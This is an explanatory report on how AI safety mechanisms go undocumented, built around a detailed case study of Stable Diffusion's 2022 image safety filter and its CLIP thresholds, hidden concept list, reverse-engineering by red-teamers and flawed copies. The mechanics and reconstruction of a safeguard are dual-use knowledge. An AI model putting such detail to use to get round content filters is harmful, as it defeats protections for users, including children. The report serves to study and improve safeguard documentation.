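# Undocumented safety mechanisms in released AI systems and the lack of coordination behind them

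## What is a safety mechanism in an AI release, and where is it documented?

A safety mechanism, or safeguard, is any part of an AI system meant to prevent harmful use or harmful output. For example, a chatbot may decline to give instructions for a bomb, and an image generator may return a blank picture instead of a nude. Developers usually combine several safeguards because each fails some of the time, a practice safety engineers call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, covers seventeen kinds of technical safeguard, from cleaning the training data to watermarking the output. The report also found that developers vary widely in how much they share about the safeguards they use.

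That variation causes practical problems. A company that builds a children's app on someone else's model needs to know what the model already blocks and what the company must block itself. A researcher testing the model needs to know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate program around it. Both rely on descriptions that may be missing, scattered over several documents, or wrong.

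### Downloaded models and hosted models

What an outsider can inspect depends first on how the developer released the model. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input into an output. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A hosted model stays on a company's servers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with all their data and code. Most downloadable models are not fully open, because their developers publish the weights without the training code or data.

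Developers publish open-weight models in repositories, which are online stores of code, model files and documentation with a history of changes. GitHub is a well-known host for code and Hugging Face for models. A fork is a copy of a repository that other people then change independently. A derivative model is a released model that someone has fine-tuned (trained further on new data), merged with another, compressed or otherwise altered. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often go through many such changes, in several jurisdictions, and that nobody can recall the copies. Their example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. Safety information can be lost along the way, which is known as documentation decay.

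Hosted models also have a chain, though a shorter one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it to the public, and the user who types the question. One company may both train and serve a model, or a cloud provider may serve a model it did not train.

### Where a safeguard can sit

The earliest place for a safeguard is the training data. Developers can remove papers on dangerous viruses, for example, before training starts, so that the model never learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies this method for open-weight models, where it is attractive because the safeguard goes wherever the weights go. Casper and colleagues read the evidence so far as showing that filtering out a whole field of science gives durable protection, while filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxic language does not. Nobody outside the developer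 can see this safeguard directly, because the weights contain no record of the missing texts, and users of a hosted service have even less information than people who download the weights. Both groups can notice that the model answers badly on some subject, but they cannot tell whether the developer removed the texts or never collected them.

Trained refusals are another safety mechanism. After the first round of training, developers train the model further to decline certain requests, largely by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. These refusals are also stored in the weights, but someone who downloads the model cannot read them there, because no single number corresponds to a rule. They have to send many requests and record which ones the model declines. A user of a hosted model can do the same but will not know whether the model or a filter in front of it declined the request.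 The developer can test the two separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests on the model alone, without the additional safeguards used in production. OpenAI also trained this model to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk, so the model can answer a question for one person and refuse the same question from another.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Some of these instructions concern safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which xAI, the developer of Grok, lists system prompts that "enforce our basic refusal policy" among its safeguards, next to safety training and filters. Someone who runs a downloaded model supplies the system prompt and therefore knows it, but users of a hosted service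 depend on what the company chooses to publish. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its Claude apps, which is used in some chats with web search turned off, and updates to the apps' prompt do not apply to the API. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the new model had become somewhat worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the app's system prompt largely fixed the problem. A developer using the API would have to know that such an instruction was needed and then write an equivalent one.

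Safety filters are separate programs that check a model's input or output and block what they judge unsafe. Simple ones compare words with a list of blocked terms. Others are classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines as "smaller, automated AI systems" that detect a restricted task or a harmful output. If the developer included a filter in the release, anyone who downloads it can see the filter and read its code, but doesn't have to keep it switched on. A user of a hosted service sees at most that a request was blocked. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much a product's behaviour can depend on these filters. They have identical weights, but Anthropic released them as two products with different safeguards, one for the general public and one for vetted partners.

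Instead of refusing a request, a filter can send it to a weaker model than the one the user picked. This happens mainly in hosted services, since an operator has to run both models and route requests between them. The operator alone decides whether the user can see the switch. A fluent answer from the weaker model may look much like one from the stronger model. If the service tells the user about the switch, it is a visible fallback.

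The last layer is the use policy, a text that sets out what people may not do with a model. It blocks nothing by itself. A hosting company can close the accounts of people who break it, but the publisher of an open-weight model usually has no way to find out about violations. Anyone can in principle read a use policy, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that its location varies. Meta puts its policy for Llama in the licence. Google keeps the policy for its Gemma models on a separate page, to which the models' documentation refers. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models that neither their documentation nor their licences mention, so a person could read everything that comes with a Qwen model and never learn that the policy exists.

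### Which document describes what, and who writes it

No single document covers all six layers. The usual arrangement is roughly this:

| Safeguard | Where its description belongs | Who usually writes that |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Model card or system card, under training data | The team that trained the model |
| Trained refusals | Model card or system card, with test results | Training and testing teams |
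| System prompt | Configuration file, or a page of published prompts | The team that runs the app |
| Input and output filters | Code and configuration files if downloadable; otherwise system card and help pages | Engineers for the code, other staff for the pages |
| Switch to a weaker model | System card, help pages, developer documentation | Product and support staff |
| Use policy | Licence or policy page | Lawyers and policy staff |

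The model card is the oldest of the documents designed specifically for AI models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it when machine learning had no standard way to document a finished model. The main concern was that models work less well for some groups of people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and such errors came to light only after companies had deployed the systems. The paper proposed that each released model come with a one- to two-page record in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as the age or skin type of the people concerned), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The intended readers included engineers, policymakers and people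 affected by a model's decisions.

None of the nine model card sections covers safeguards. That was reasonable for the models of the time. The paper's two sample cards describe a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, neither of which had anything to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that companies would withhold some details, and wrote that the model details section did not require them to reveal proprietary training techniques.

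The format then spread to models that did need safeguards. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the card is a README.md file in the model's repository. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says publishers may leave out sections or the whole card. The company's template still has no heading for safeguards. The closest places are the training data section, which may link to documentation about filtering, and a recommendations field, where Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* mentions "filtering explicit content" as something a publisher might advise. A publisher who ships a working filter therefore has to decide where to describe it. The field that names a derivative's base model is also optional.

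Developers of hosted models usually publish a system card instead, a longer report on a model's testing and safeguards. The one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 319 pages long at release. But in the parts of their cards on training data, Anthropic and OpenAI each describe the filtering of that data in about one sentence.

A single model card tends to need several authors. Hugging Face divides the work among a developer, who writes the code and runs the training; a "sociotechnic", who may be a lawyer or an ethicist and writes about bias and risks; and a project organizer, who describes the model and its uses and answers questions about the card. One person can fill all three roles, and in a small project often does. In a larger one, the engineer who knows what a filter checks and the person who writes about risks may never look at each other's files. Some authors work for different organisations,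 because a deployer can put its own filters around a model that another company trained and documented.

The documents also diverge over time, because a system card appears on release day and the safeguards keep changing afterward. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* dates an update of the biology classifier to August 6, 2026, two months after the system card, and says the update would reach the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft later. For a while, customers could use the same model under the same name with different filters, depending on where they bought access.

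### Four conditions of disclosure

Whether a safeguard has been described is separate from whether people notice it working. Four conditions recur in practice.

A safeguard can be *documented and visible in use*. According to the same Anthropic help page, when a classifier stops a request to a current Fable model in one of the company's apps and another model takes over, the user sees a notice about the switch and a label with the name of the model that answered.

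A safety mechanism can be *documented but invisible in use*. In the first version of the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic disclosed that it limited the model's help with building frontier language models and that users would not see this happen. Readers of the card could know the safeguard existed, but nobody could tell from an answer whether it had applied. Willison drew attention to the disclosure in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Two days after release, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback.

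Sometimes the *code is public but the contents are hidden*. Anyone could read the code of the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022. But the code included the concepts it checked for only as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text or images, with similar numbers for similar meanings.

Finally, a safeguard can be *undisclosed*. Clear examples are scarce because nobody can cite a safeguard that has not been disclosed or discovered. Partly undisclosed safeguards are easier to find. Casper and colleagues found it difficult to compare how well different developers' filtering of training data works, because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed and how much computing power the removal took.

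### Two questions to ask of any safeguard

In all of these cases, finding out what the safeguard does requires access to the running system, either to its code or to enough of its responses to work out a pattern. Checking whether its description matches also requires a description specific enough to be wrong. A sentence such as "the model includes safety filters" fits almost any filter, so a reader learns very little from it.

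Documentation is easiest to compare with a running safeguard when the safeguard is a filter that works from a list. The published list is the set of terms, concepts or rules that a developer or contributor has publicly said the safeguard checks. The deployed list is the set it actually checks. The two can differ unless someone is responsible for keeping them the same. Mismatches can occur without bad faith, even in careful documents. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card because the card had described a change to one benchmark's grading that was not yet in the runs behind the published scores. That error concerned a test score and did little harm, but a similar error in a filter's description could do more. In one respect a wrong list is worse than no list, because people who find no description know they need to test the filter, but may well not test it if they find a plausible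 list.

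## How did Stable Diffusion's safety filter work, and what did its documentation leave out?

Stable Diffusion generates images from written prompts. Stability AI released it publicly on 22 August 2022, working with Hugging Face and CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich. It was an open-weight model, unlike hosted rivals such as OpenAI's DALL·E 2.

The download included a safety filter that ran by default. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described it in a few sentences as an "AI-based Safety Classifier" that "understands concepts and other factors in generations" and removes pictures the user may not want. The announcement did not name any of the concepts. The filter only compares each picture with a fixed set of concepts, and its code contains no "other factors".

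*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the filter. (Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the Centre for the Governance of AI, could find no document that explained the filter's design, so they worked it out from the public code. They studied version 1.4, the one in the public release, and presented the work at a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

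### How the filter reached a decision

The filter checked the finished picture and never received the prompt. It relied on CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. In the version used here, each encoder turns its input into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Because OpenAI trained the two encoders together, a photo of a horse and the words "a horse" get similar embeddings. The filter's developers used this similarity to check pictures against phrases. They ran each phrase through the text encoder once and shipped only the resulting embeddings.

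To compare a picture with a phrase, the filter computes their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For a picture's embedding a and a phrase's embedding b, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₇₆₈b₇₆₈) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the two lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The code calls this function "cosine_distance", which is confusing. A distance should shrink as two things become more alike, but this number grows.

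The filter then goes through four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the new picture into an embedding.
2. The filter compares that embedding with three stored "special care" embeddings, which have thresholds of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22. If the similarity exceeds the threshold for any of them, the filter sets an adjustment to 0.01. Otherwise the adjustment stays at 0.
3. The filter compares the picture with 17 stored concept embeddings. For each one it takes the similarity, subtracts that concept's threshold (between 0.18 and 0.22) and adds the adjustment.
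4. If any of the 17 results is above zero, the filter replaces the whole picture with a black one.

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold is 0.19, and matches no special care concept. The result is 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005, so the picture passes if it also stays under the other sixteen thresholds. If another picture has the same similarity but does match a special care concept, the result is 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005, and the filter blocks it. In effect, a special care match lowers every threshold by 0.01, which is a quarter of the 0.04 range that the thresholds span.

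All three special care concepts describe children. Matching one of them never blocks a picture by itself, so an ordinary photo of a child at a birthday party should pass. Matching two or three has no more effect than matching one. Rando and colleagues explain the rule correctly in their main text, but the pseudocode in their appendix reverses it, applying the extra 0.01 to pictures that do *not* match. A filter rebuilt from the appendix would be more lenient toward pictures of children than toward other pictures. The surviving copies of the code agree with the main text.

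When the filter blocked a picture, the user got a black image and a warning about "potential NSFW content" (NSFW means "not safe for work"), with advice to try another prompt or another seed (the random number that starts each picture). *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) quotes the original code at length. The code shows that the filter recorded a score for every concept and a list of the concepts that exceeded their thresholds, but returned only a yes or no for each picture. Even the full record would have identified the concepts only by number.

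### What outsiders could not find out

Rando and colleagues examined the filter in September 2022, about a month after the release. They could read all of its code and download all of its parameters, but they still lacked five things that an application builder would want.

| Missing in September 2022 | What outsiders had instead |
|---|---|
| The terms behind the concepts | 20 lists of 768 numbers |
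| The reason for each threshold | The bare thresholds |
| An explanation of the special care rule | A loop in the code |
| A model card for the filter | A repository that held the filter's weights and no card |
| The identity of the encoder | A mention in code changes that nobody had merged |

Someone reading the code could learn that the filter had 17 concepts and three special ones, but not what any of them was. The code contains only placeholders, each set to 1, for the thresholds and embeddings. The real values load from a separate 1.22-gigabyte file that holds the filter's weights.

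Of the 17 concepts, nine have a threshold of 0.19, five have 0.21, and the other three have 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. Somebody presumably tried out values and adjusted them by eye, but no document gave the test pictures or the error rate that the developers were aiming for. Without this information, a builder cannot tell whether 0.21 was chosen deliberately or left over from an early trial, and has no basis for changing it.

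In its announcement, Stability AI said users could "readily" adjust the filter's parameters, but the only guidance was a two-line comment in the code, next to the adjustment's starting value of 0. According to the comment, a higher value makes the filter stronger but also makes it block more harmless pictures. Nobody documented how many more. In one later copy of the file, which carries a Hugging Face (2023) copyright notice, someone has lowered the starting value, making the filter more lenient.

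Rando and colleagues eventually found the encoder's identity in unmerged commits, which are proposed changes to a codebase that its maintainers have not accepted. The encoder was a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14. OpenAI had warned in its model card for CLIP that performance was uneven across groups of people, but builders could not apply those warnings to the filter without knowing that it used CLIP, and which version.

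### Three days before release

Stability AI announced a controlled release of Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August 2022, and that version had no safety filter. An engineer at Hugging Face finished adding one to the official code in a change dated 19 August, three days before the public release (von Platen, 2022). Esser, one of Stable Diffusion's creators, merged the change.

The work was still unfinished on 19 August, when von Platen moved the filter ahead of the step that saved the pictures. In the previous draft, the script saved the pictures first, so the filter could not have affected what the user received.

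The filter's weights were added to the generator's repository, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022), on 20 August. On release day, the filter also got its own repository, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022), which contained the weights but no model card.

A controlled release is partly meant to let researchers find problems before the public does. Researchers had the generator without the filter for nine days, then both for at most three days before the public release. Rando and colleagues consider the filter's absence from the early release a serious omission. The hurry probably also explains some of the missing documentation, but not why the filter's repository then had no model card for three months.

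### What the two model cards added

The first real description appeared eight days after the release, and it appeared on the generator's model card, not with the filter. The contributor natolambert, in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, proposed a short section headed "Safety Module", which von Platen and natolambert added on 30 August, according to the card's history on Hugging Face (2022). The new section told readers that the filter compares finished pictures with fixed NSFW concepts, and that the concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". (The developers later gave Rando and colleagues a different reason, which was to spare users the explicit words.)

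Rando and colleagues overstated slightly when they wrote in September that the filter's design "is not documented". An outline existed, but it supplied none of the five missing items in the table above, and part of it was wrong. According to the new section, the filter compares the "class probability" of harmful concepts, but the code computes no probabilities. Someone who read the section and then found a threshold of 0.19 might conclude that the filter blocks any picture with a 19 percent chance of being explicit, when 0.19 is a cosine similarity, not a probability. The section also says the comparison happens in CLIP's text model. That model produced the stored embeddings, but the image encoder processes each new picture.

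These look like honest mistakes by someone trying to help. In the discussion attached to the edit, natolambert explained that users ought to know how the filter works and asked others to point out anything incorrect. Von Platen merged the text with the errors still in it. Another user then asked whether the card could give at least "broad hints what is detected besides nudity". The filter detected only sexual content, but no one in the discussion said so. Someone forwarded the question to two colleagues, and the discussion ends there.

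The filter's own repository got a model card on 25 November 2022, after Rando and colleagues had published their findings. Ezi Ozoani wrote it with CompVis and the Hugging Face team. *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* follows Hugging Face's standard template. The phrase "More information needed" appears in it more than twenty times, including in the fields for training data, testing data, results, licence, contact and "Developed by".

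The card is mostly about CLIP. It names CLIP as the parent model and quotes OpenAI's description of the ViT-L/14 encoder, which closed one of the five gaps. It also quotes OpenAI's figures on how accurately CLIP classifies people by gender, race and age. Those figures are for a different task and don't measure how often this filter blocks harmless pictures of women compared with harmless pictures of men, which is the kind of comparison Mitchell and colleagues had designed model cards to report. The card describes the filter's purpose in one sentence: "This model can be used for identifying NSFW image".

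The card also contradicts itself about which software library to use. The instructions are to use the filter with Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, and not with Transformers, the company's library for language and other models. But the sample code further down loads the filter from Transformers. In December 2023 a user called Wok proposed a change to the repository titled "Fix imports", which CompVis had not merged by November 2025. At that point the main history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* still consisted of the same three entries as in 2022: the creation of the repository, the upload of the weights and the card.

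By then the unfilled card also appeared on Replicate, which runs other people's models for a fee and offers a hosted version of the filter. In July 2026, Replicate charged about two cents a run for the filter. Its *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* had the same text as the original, with "More information needed" in the same places and no developer named.

### What the filter covered, and what it blocked by mistake

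Rando and colleagues identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. After their paper came out, someone pointed them to a plain list of the terms in an unlinked repository. The list confirmed their findings, although it differed from the running filter in one respect. All 17 concepts refer to nudity or sex. Some are single words for body parts or acts, and others are general labels for adult material. None refers to violence, gore, self-harm, hate symbols or drugs.

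Tests of the running filter confirmed this. It let through every violent picture the researchers generated, including pictures of violence against children. The special care rule did not block these pictures because it only tightens the thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts, and a picture far from all 17 passes even under the tighter thresholds. The developers had evidently thought about protecting children, and the rule may well have helped with the sexual images it was meant for, but a reader who knew only that the filter applied "special care" to children would have expected broader protection.

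The filter also had no concept for real people, so it did not prevent realistic pictures of public figures in invented situations. OpenAI prohibited such pictures in DALL·E at the time.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, larger test that gives some idea of how much the filter's narrow coverage missed. In a public competition, people looked for harmless-sounding prompts that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. Professional raters then judged roughly 1,500 of the results, with five raters per picture. Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 40% of the pictures that most raters considered unsafe and about 4% of those that most considered safe.

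The 40% figure is a poor measure of how often the filter misses sexual content in everyday use. The competition's definition of "unsafe" included violence, stereotypes and hate symbols, which the filter was not built to detect. Contestants were also looking for failures, and some of the pictures came from DALL·E 2 or other versions of Stable Diffusion. The figure better reflects what happens when somebody treats the filter as a general safety check, as a builder might after reading the phrase "AI-based Safety Classifier".

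The filter also blocked harmless images. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, though the pictures were not explicit. When they replaced the name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked nothing. They made only 15 attempts with a single Trump prompt, and the true rate for that prompt could plausibly lie anywhere between about 30% and 75%, but the contrast with the other names is unlikely to be chance. The blocked pictures were all too close to a general label for adult material, and a few were also close to two similar labels. The researchers think CLIP had learned an odd association from its training data. Nobody chose to protect or target a politician, but a user with no documentation to consult could easily have suspected that someone had.

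Abstract art also triggered the filter. Twitter user Hannu Töyrylä shared abstract pictures that matched both a special care concept and at least one sexual concept, so the filter treated them as likely nude images involving a child.

It is sometimes unclear whether the filter blocked a picture by mistake. CVPR Daily, the newsletter of a computer vision conference, mentions that the plain prompt "Asian woman" might produce a black square and leave the user puzzled. The filter may have misjudged a harmless portrait, or Stable Diffusion may have produced nudity nobody asked for and the filter correctly blocked it. The user sees the same black square either way. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three widely used filters of this type and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday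 activities. The model card for Stable Diffusion's filter might have shown users whether it had the same fault, but the fields for test results were empty.

### What this cost people who built applications

The lack of documentation most harmed builders who thought they had more protection than they did. Boykis reports that the generator's model card listed "egregious violence and gore" among the misuses of the model. The same card described a filter for NSFW concepts, a label many people use for gore as well as pornography, so a builder could reasonably have concluded that the filter covered violence. Rando and colleagues argue that the lack of documentation kept developers from judging the risks and adding stronger protection where needed. A builder who knew that the filter covered only sexual content could easily have added a second filter for violence.

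It was also hard to find out why the filter had blocked an image. Boykis, a machine learning engineer who had worked on content moderation, wanted an illustration of dolphins for a blog post about embeddings and got a black square. Hugging Face's tutorial suggested changing the prompt or the seed. Boykis read the research paper and the source code but could conclude only that the filter had matched the image to one of 17 sexual terms. The filter had computed which term it was but discarded the result. Each retry also required generating a whole new image, because the filter runs only after an image is finished.

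Some builders turned the filter off. Ventura, in *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images*, reported getting a black image for every prompt, including the tutorial's own example of an astronaut riding a horse. After getting no explanation, Ventura concluded that the filter was "too aggressive" and disabled it. According to another post in the thread, one series of graphics cards produces solid green images with Stable Diffusion unless the user changes a setting. If Ventura had such a card, the filter may have been reacting to corrupted images, and Ventura may have disabled a safeguard because of a hardware fault. A warning that gave the matched concept and its score would have made that problem much easier to spot.

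Even a correct block was awkward for a website with customers. *Making Stable Diffusion Safer for Third Parties*, a thread for developers, rates the default filter as "pretty good" at catching the occasional explicit picture that comes from an ordinary prompt. Its complaint is that a customer who asked for something innocent then gets a black square or an error, and the site's owner has nothing useful to tell them. The thread also notes that the filter covers only sexual content, so some developers did know about that limit.

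Developers kept adopting the filter. In May 2024 rickstaa (2024), in *integrate NSFW safety checker*, added it to another project's tools for generating and altering images, first as an option and then as the default. According to the description of the change, users would be notified when an image was NSFW. Rando and colleagues had already published a paper explaining that this meant only sexual content, but the repository that supplied the filter still did not include this information.

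## How does a published safety list come to differ from the one in use?

The plain list that surfaced after Rando and colleagues published their paper resolved most of the remaining questions about Stable Diffusion's filter. But it differed from the filter in use, and the researchers could not find out why. The list was in a LAION GitHub repository. LAION is a non-profit that assembles large collections of captioned pictures, and Stable Diffusion was trained on one such collection, which Boykis puts at 2.3 billion pictures. The list therefore came from a group close to the model, but not one of the three that released it.

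### Four versions of one list

According to Rando and colleagues, LAION's file lists five special care concepts, while the filter uses three. The researchers did not name the two extra concepts, and they reported no difference in the 17 concepts that can block a picture.

A special care match lowers the other thresholds by only 0.01, so the two missing concepts could change the result only for a picture that resembled one of them, resembled none of the three in use, and fell within 0.01 of a threshold. Still, a builder who relied on LAION's file would have been wrong about which pictures get the stricter treatment.

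The difference could have more than one explanation. Someone may have tested all five concepts and dropped two, which would have been worth documenting. Or someone may have added two to the file after the filter's developers had computed the embeddings, in which case the additions never reached users.

The repository's front page, *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (Schuhmann, 2022), describes a different filter, a small trained classifier that takes a CLIP embedding and returns one score between 0 and 1. The page mentions neither the list nor Stable Diffusion, so a visitor would not have learned what the list was for. Both filters use the same version of CLIP and look for NSFW pictures, so a visitor could easily have mistaken the list for the classifier's settings.

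By late September 2022 someone had asked on GitHub what the filter's original concepts were, but the developers did not point to LAION's file. They may not have known about it, or they may have kept quiet because they had hidden the concepts on purpose, as natolambert had written in the model card. Deliberate hiding makes errors in a public list hard to fix, because the developers cannot correct them without revealing the actual concepts.

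Four versions of the list were eventually in circulation:

| Version | Form | 17 blocking concepts | Special care concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's file | Plain words | No difference reported | 5 |
| The running filter | Embeddings only | The deployed list | 3 |
| Rando and colleagues' reconstruction | Words with thresholds | 2 wrong guesses | 3, with 1 wrong guess |
| A demonstration app on Hugging Face | Words typed into the code | The same 2 guesses, marked "approximation" | 3, with the same guess marked |

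Rando and colleagues reconstructed the list by comparing the stored embeddings with those of candidate words. A similarity of 1 meant an exact match. Three entries had only near matches, with similarities of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95, and the researchers printed their best guesses for these.

Two of the guesses did little harm. One was "small girl" instead of "little girl", and the other left out the word "visible". But the researchers also guessed "naked person" where the real entry was "naked child". This guess had the lowest similarity score of the three, but only by 0.01, so nobody could tell from the scores that this error mattered most.

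The mistake misleads readers about how the filter protects children. In the guessed list, none of the 17 blocking concepts mentions children, so the filter appears to cover them only through the special care rule, which cannot block a picture by itself. One of the 17 actually concerns children directly, but the list gives it as "naked person", which looks redundant next to "naked" and "nude". A builder who wanted fewer false alarms might have deleted that entry, and with it the only blocking concept about children.

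That entry also has the highest threshold of the 17, at 0.22, so a picture needs a higher similarity score to trigger it than to trigger any other. This may be justified, because CLIP's scores for different phrases are not on a common scale. But a reader who thought the entry was about adults would have had little reason to ask why its threshold was so high.

After seeing LAION's file, Rando and colleagues added the correct entries to the text of their paper's appendix. The table in that appendix still contains their guesses, so anyone who uses only the table will repeat its mistakes.

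The demonstration app repeats them. Its author typed the concept names into the code in a fixed order, one for each stored embedding. When an embedding matches, the app logs the name in the same position. If a picture triggered the entry about naked children, the log would read "naked person (approximation)", which at least marks the name as uncertain.

A more serious fault is that the app would almost never return a concept, however explicit the picture. It labels each score "confidence" and returns only the concepts that score above 0.4. But the score is the picture's similarity to the concept minus a threshold of about 0.2, so a concept would need a similarity of about 0.6 to appear, and CLIP rarely gives a picture and a matching phrase much more than 0.35. A cut-off of 0.4 would make sense for a probability. The generator's model card had wrongly described these scores as probabilities,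 but there is no evidence that the app's author took the idea from there.

### Errors in the pseudocode and in the code's own comment

The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix, which reverses the special care rule, can give the opposite verdict on the same picture. A copy of the filter's code with a Hugging Face (2023) copyright notice allows a direct comparison. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.205 to a blocked concept whose threshold is 0.21:

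| The picture matches | Result in the code | Result in the pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| All three special care concepts | 0.205 − 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.005, blocked | 0.205 − 0.21 = −0.005, passes |
| None of them | 0.205 − 0.21 = −0.005, passes | 0.205 − 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.005, blocked |

The pseudocode differs from the code in two smaller ways. It resets the adjustment for each special care concept, so only the last of the three has any effect, whereas in the code a match with any of them is enough to trigger the adjustment. It also compares the special care similarities with the thresholds for the ordinary concepts, while the code has separate thresholds for each group.

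These errors don't undermine the paper's findings, because the researchers tested the running filter. They would matter to someone who rebuilt the filter from the appendix, which is an ordinary use of pseudocode.

The code's comment that raising the adjustment strengthens the filter is also misleading. Suppose a builder raises the starting value from 0 to 0.05. Most pictures now have 0.05 added to their scores, but when a picture matches a special care concept, the code replaces the builder's 0.05 with 0.01. The filter then flags pictures of children less readily than other pictures, the same inversion as in the pseudocode. The demonstration app contains the same lines, so the fault probably dates from the original code.

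The effect of the builder's change also depends on which version of the filter runs. The 2023 copy includes a second version for ONNX, a format that lets a model run in different software. In the ONNX version, a higher starting value makes special care matches more likely but is never added to the scores for the 17 blocking concepts, so a builder could set it to 0.05 and see almost no change.

The two versions can disagree even when nobody has changed a setting. The ordinary version rounds each score to three decimal places before checking whether it is above zero, so a picture that exceeds a threshold by 0.0004 passes. The ONNX version does not round, so it blocks the same picture. Very few pictures fall in that gap, but if a developer tests one version and ships the other, the shipped version may treat some pictures differently from the one tested.

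### What happened as people copied the filter

Although the ONNX version of the 2023 copy still turns a blocked picture black, the ordinary version also lacks this step. It only returns a yes or no for each picture. This is a reasonable design if the surrounding program acts on the answer, but a builder who swaps in the copy can't rely on it to black out blocked pictures.

Bumblebee, a library for running models in the programming language Elixir, contains a more careful rewrite of the filter. It implements the special care rule correctly and explains it in a comment. It also leaves out the adjustable starting value, so the fault described above cannot occur. The rewrite loads its embeddings and thresholds from the original filter's weights, so the deployed list stays the same unless someone changes those weights.

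Bumblebee's documentation is less detailed than its code. The file names none of the concepts, and its only reference is a link to the safety section of the generator's model card, which contains errors. Bumblebee also uses "sensitive" for the three special care concepts and "unsafe" for the 17 blocking ones, while Rando and colleagues use "sensitive" for the 17. A reader of both accounts could easily confuse the two groups.

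A re-uploaded version of the filter on Hugging Face came with the same unfilled CompVis model card as the hosted version on Replicate. Both versions kept the original documentation, but it contained very little information.

PromptLayer's page on the CompVis filter made the filter's model card more misleading. The card includes figures from OpenAI's bias tests of how well CLIP classifies people by gender, race and age. PromptLayer lists these figures as "Core Capabilities" of the filter, including a "racial classification capability" of about 93%, although the filter's code does not classify people by race. A company choosing a filter could reject this one for something it does not do, or believe that someone had tested it for fairness.

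Researchers who use the filter as a baseline also depend on second-hand descriptions. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* takes its settings for the filter from Leu and colleagues and its code from a public notebook by Rando. It mentions the 17 blocking concepts but omits the special care ones. For the image encoder, it cites work on independently trained versions of CLIP instead of OpenAI's original. This is probably a citation error, since Rando wrote the notebook for the real filter. But embeddings from separately trained encoders are not comparable, so a filter built with one of the cited encoders would give meaningless scores.

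One of the paper's test sets has 442 pictures, of which 205 are unsafe, showing nudity, violence, blood or firearms. The filter checks only for sexual content, so a poor result on that set would partly reflect this narrow scope and not how well the filter detects nudity. The paper describes the 17 concepts as "NSFW", which does not warn readers that the filter covers only sexual content. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) avoided the filter because of its high rate of false alarms and used two other classifiers.

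### Six causes, and how good the evidence is

The discrepancies have several causes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Cause | Case in Stable Diffusion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers never published the list | The release contained only embeddings | Proven, and deliberate according to the model card |
| Someone published a list without a link to the product | LAION's file | Mismatch proven, reason unknown |
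| Outsiders reconstructed the list | Three wrong guesses | Proven by LAION's file |
| Someone copied the code and changed it | The copy that no longer blackens pictures | Change proven, no known harm |
| Someone described the safeguard wrongly | The reversed pseudocode | Proven |
| Developers changed the list without notice | None known | The filter's own repository had no later change to its weights as of November 2025 |

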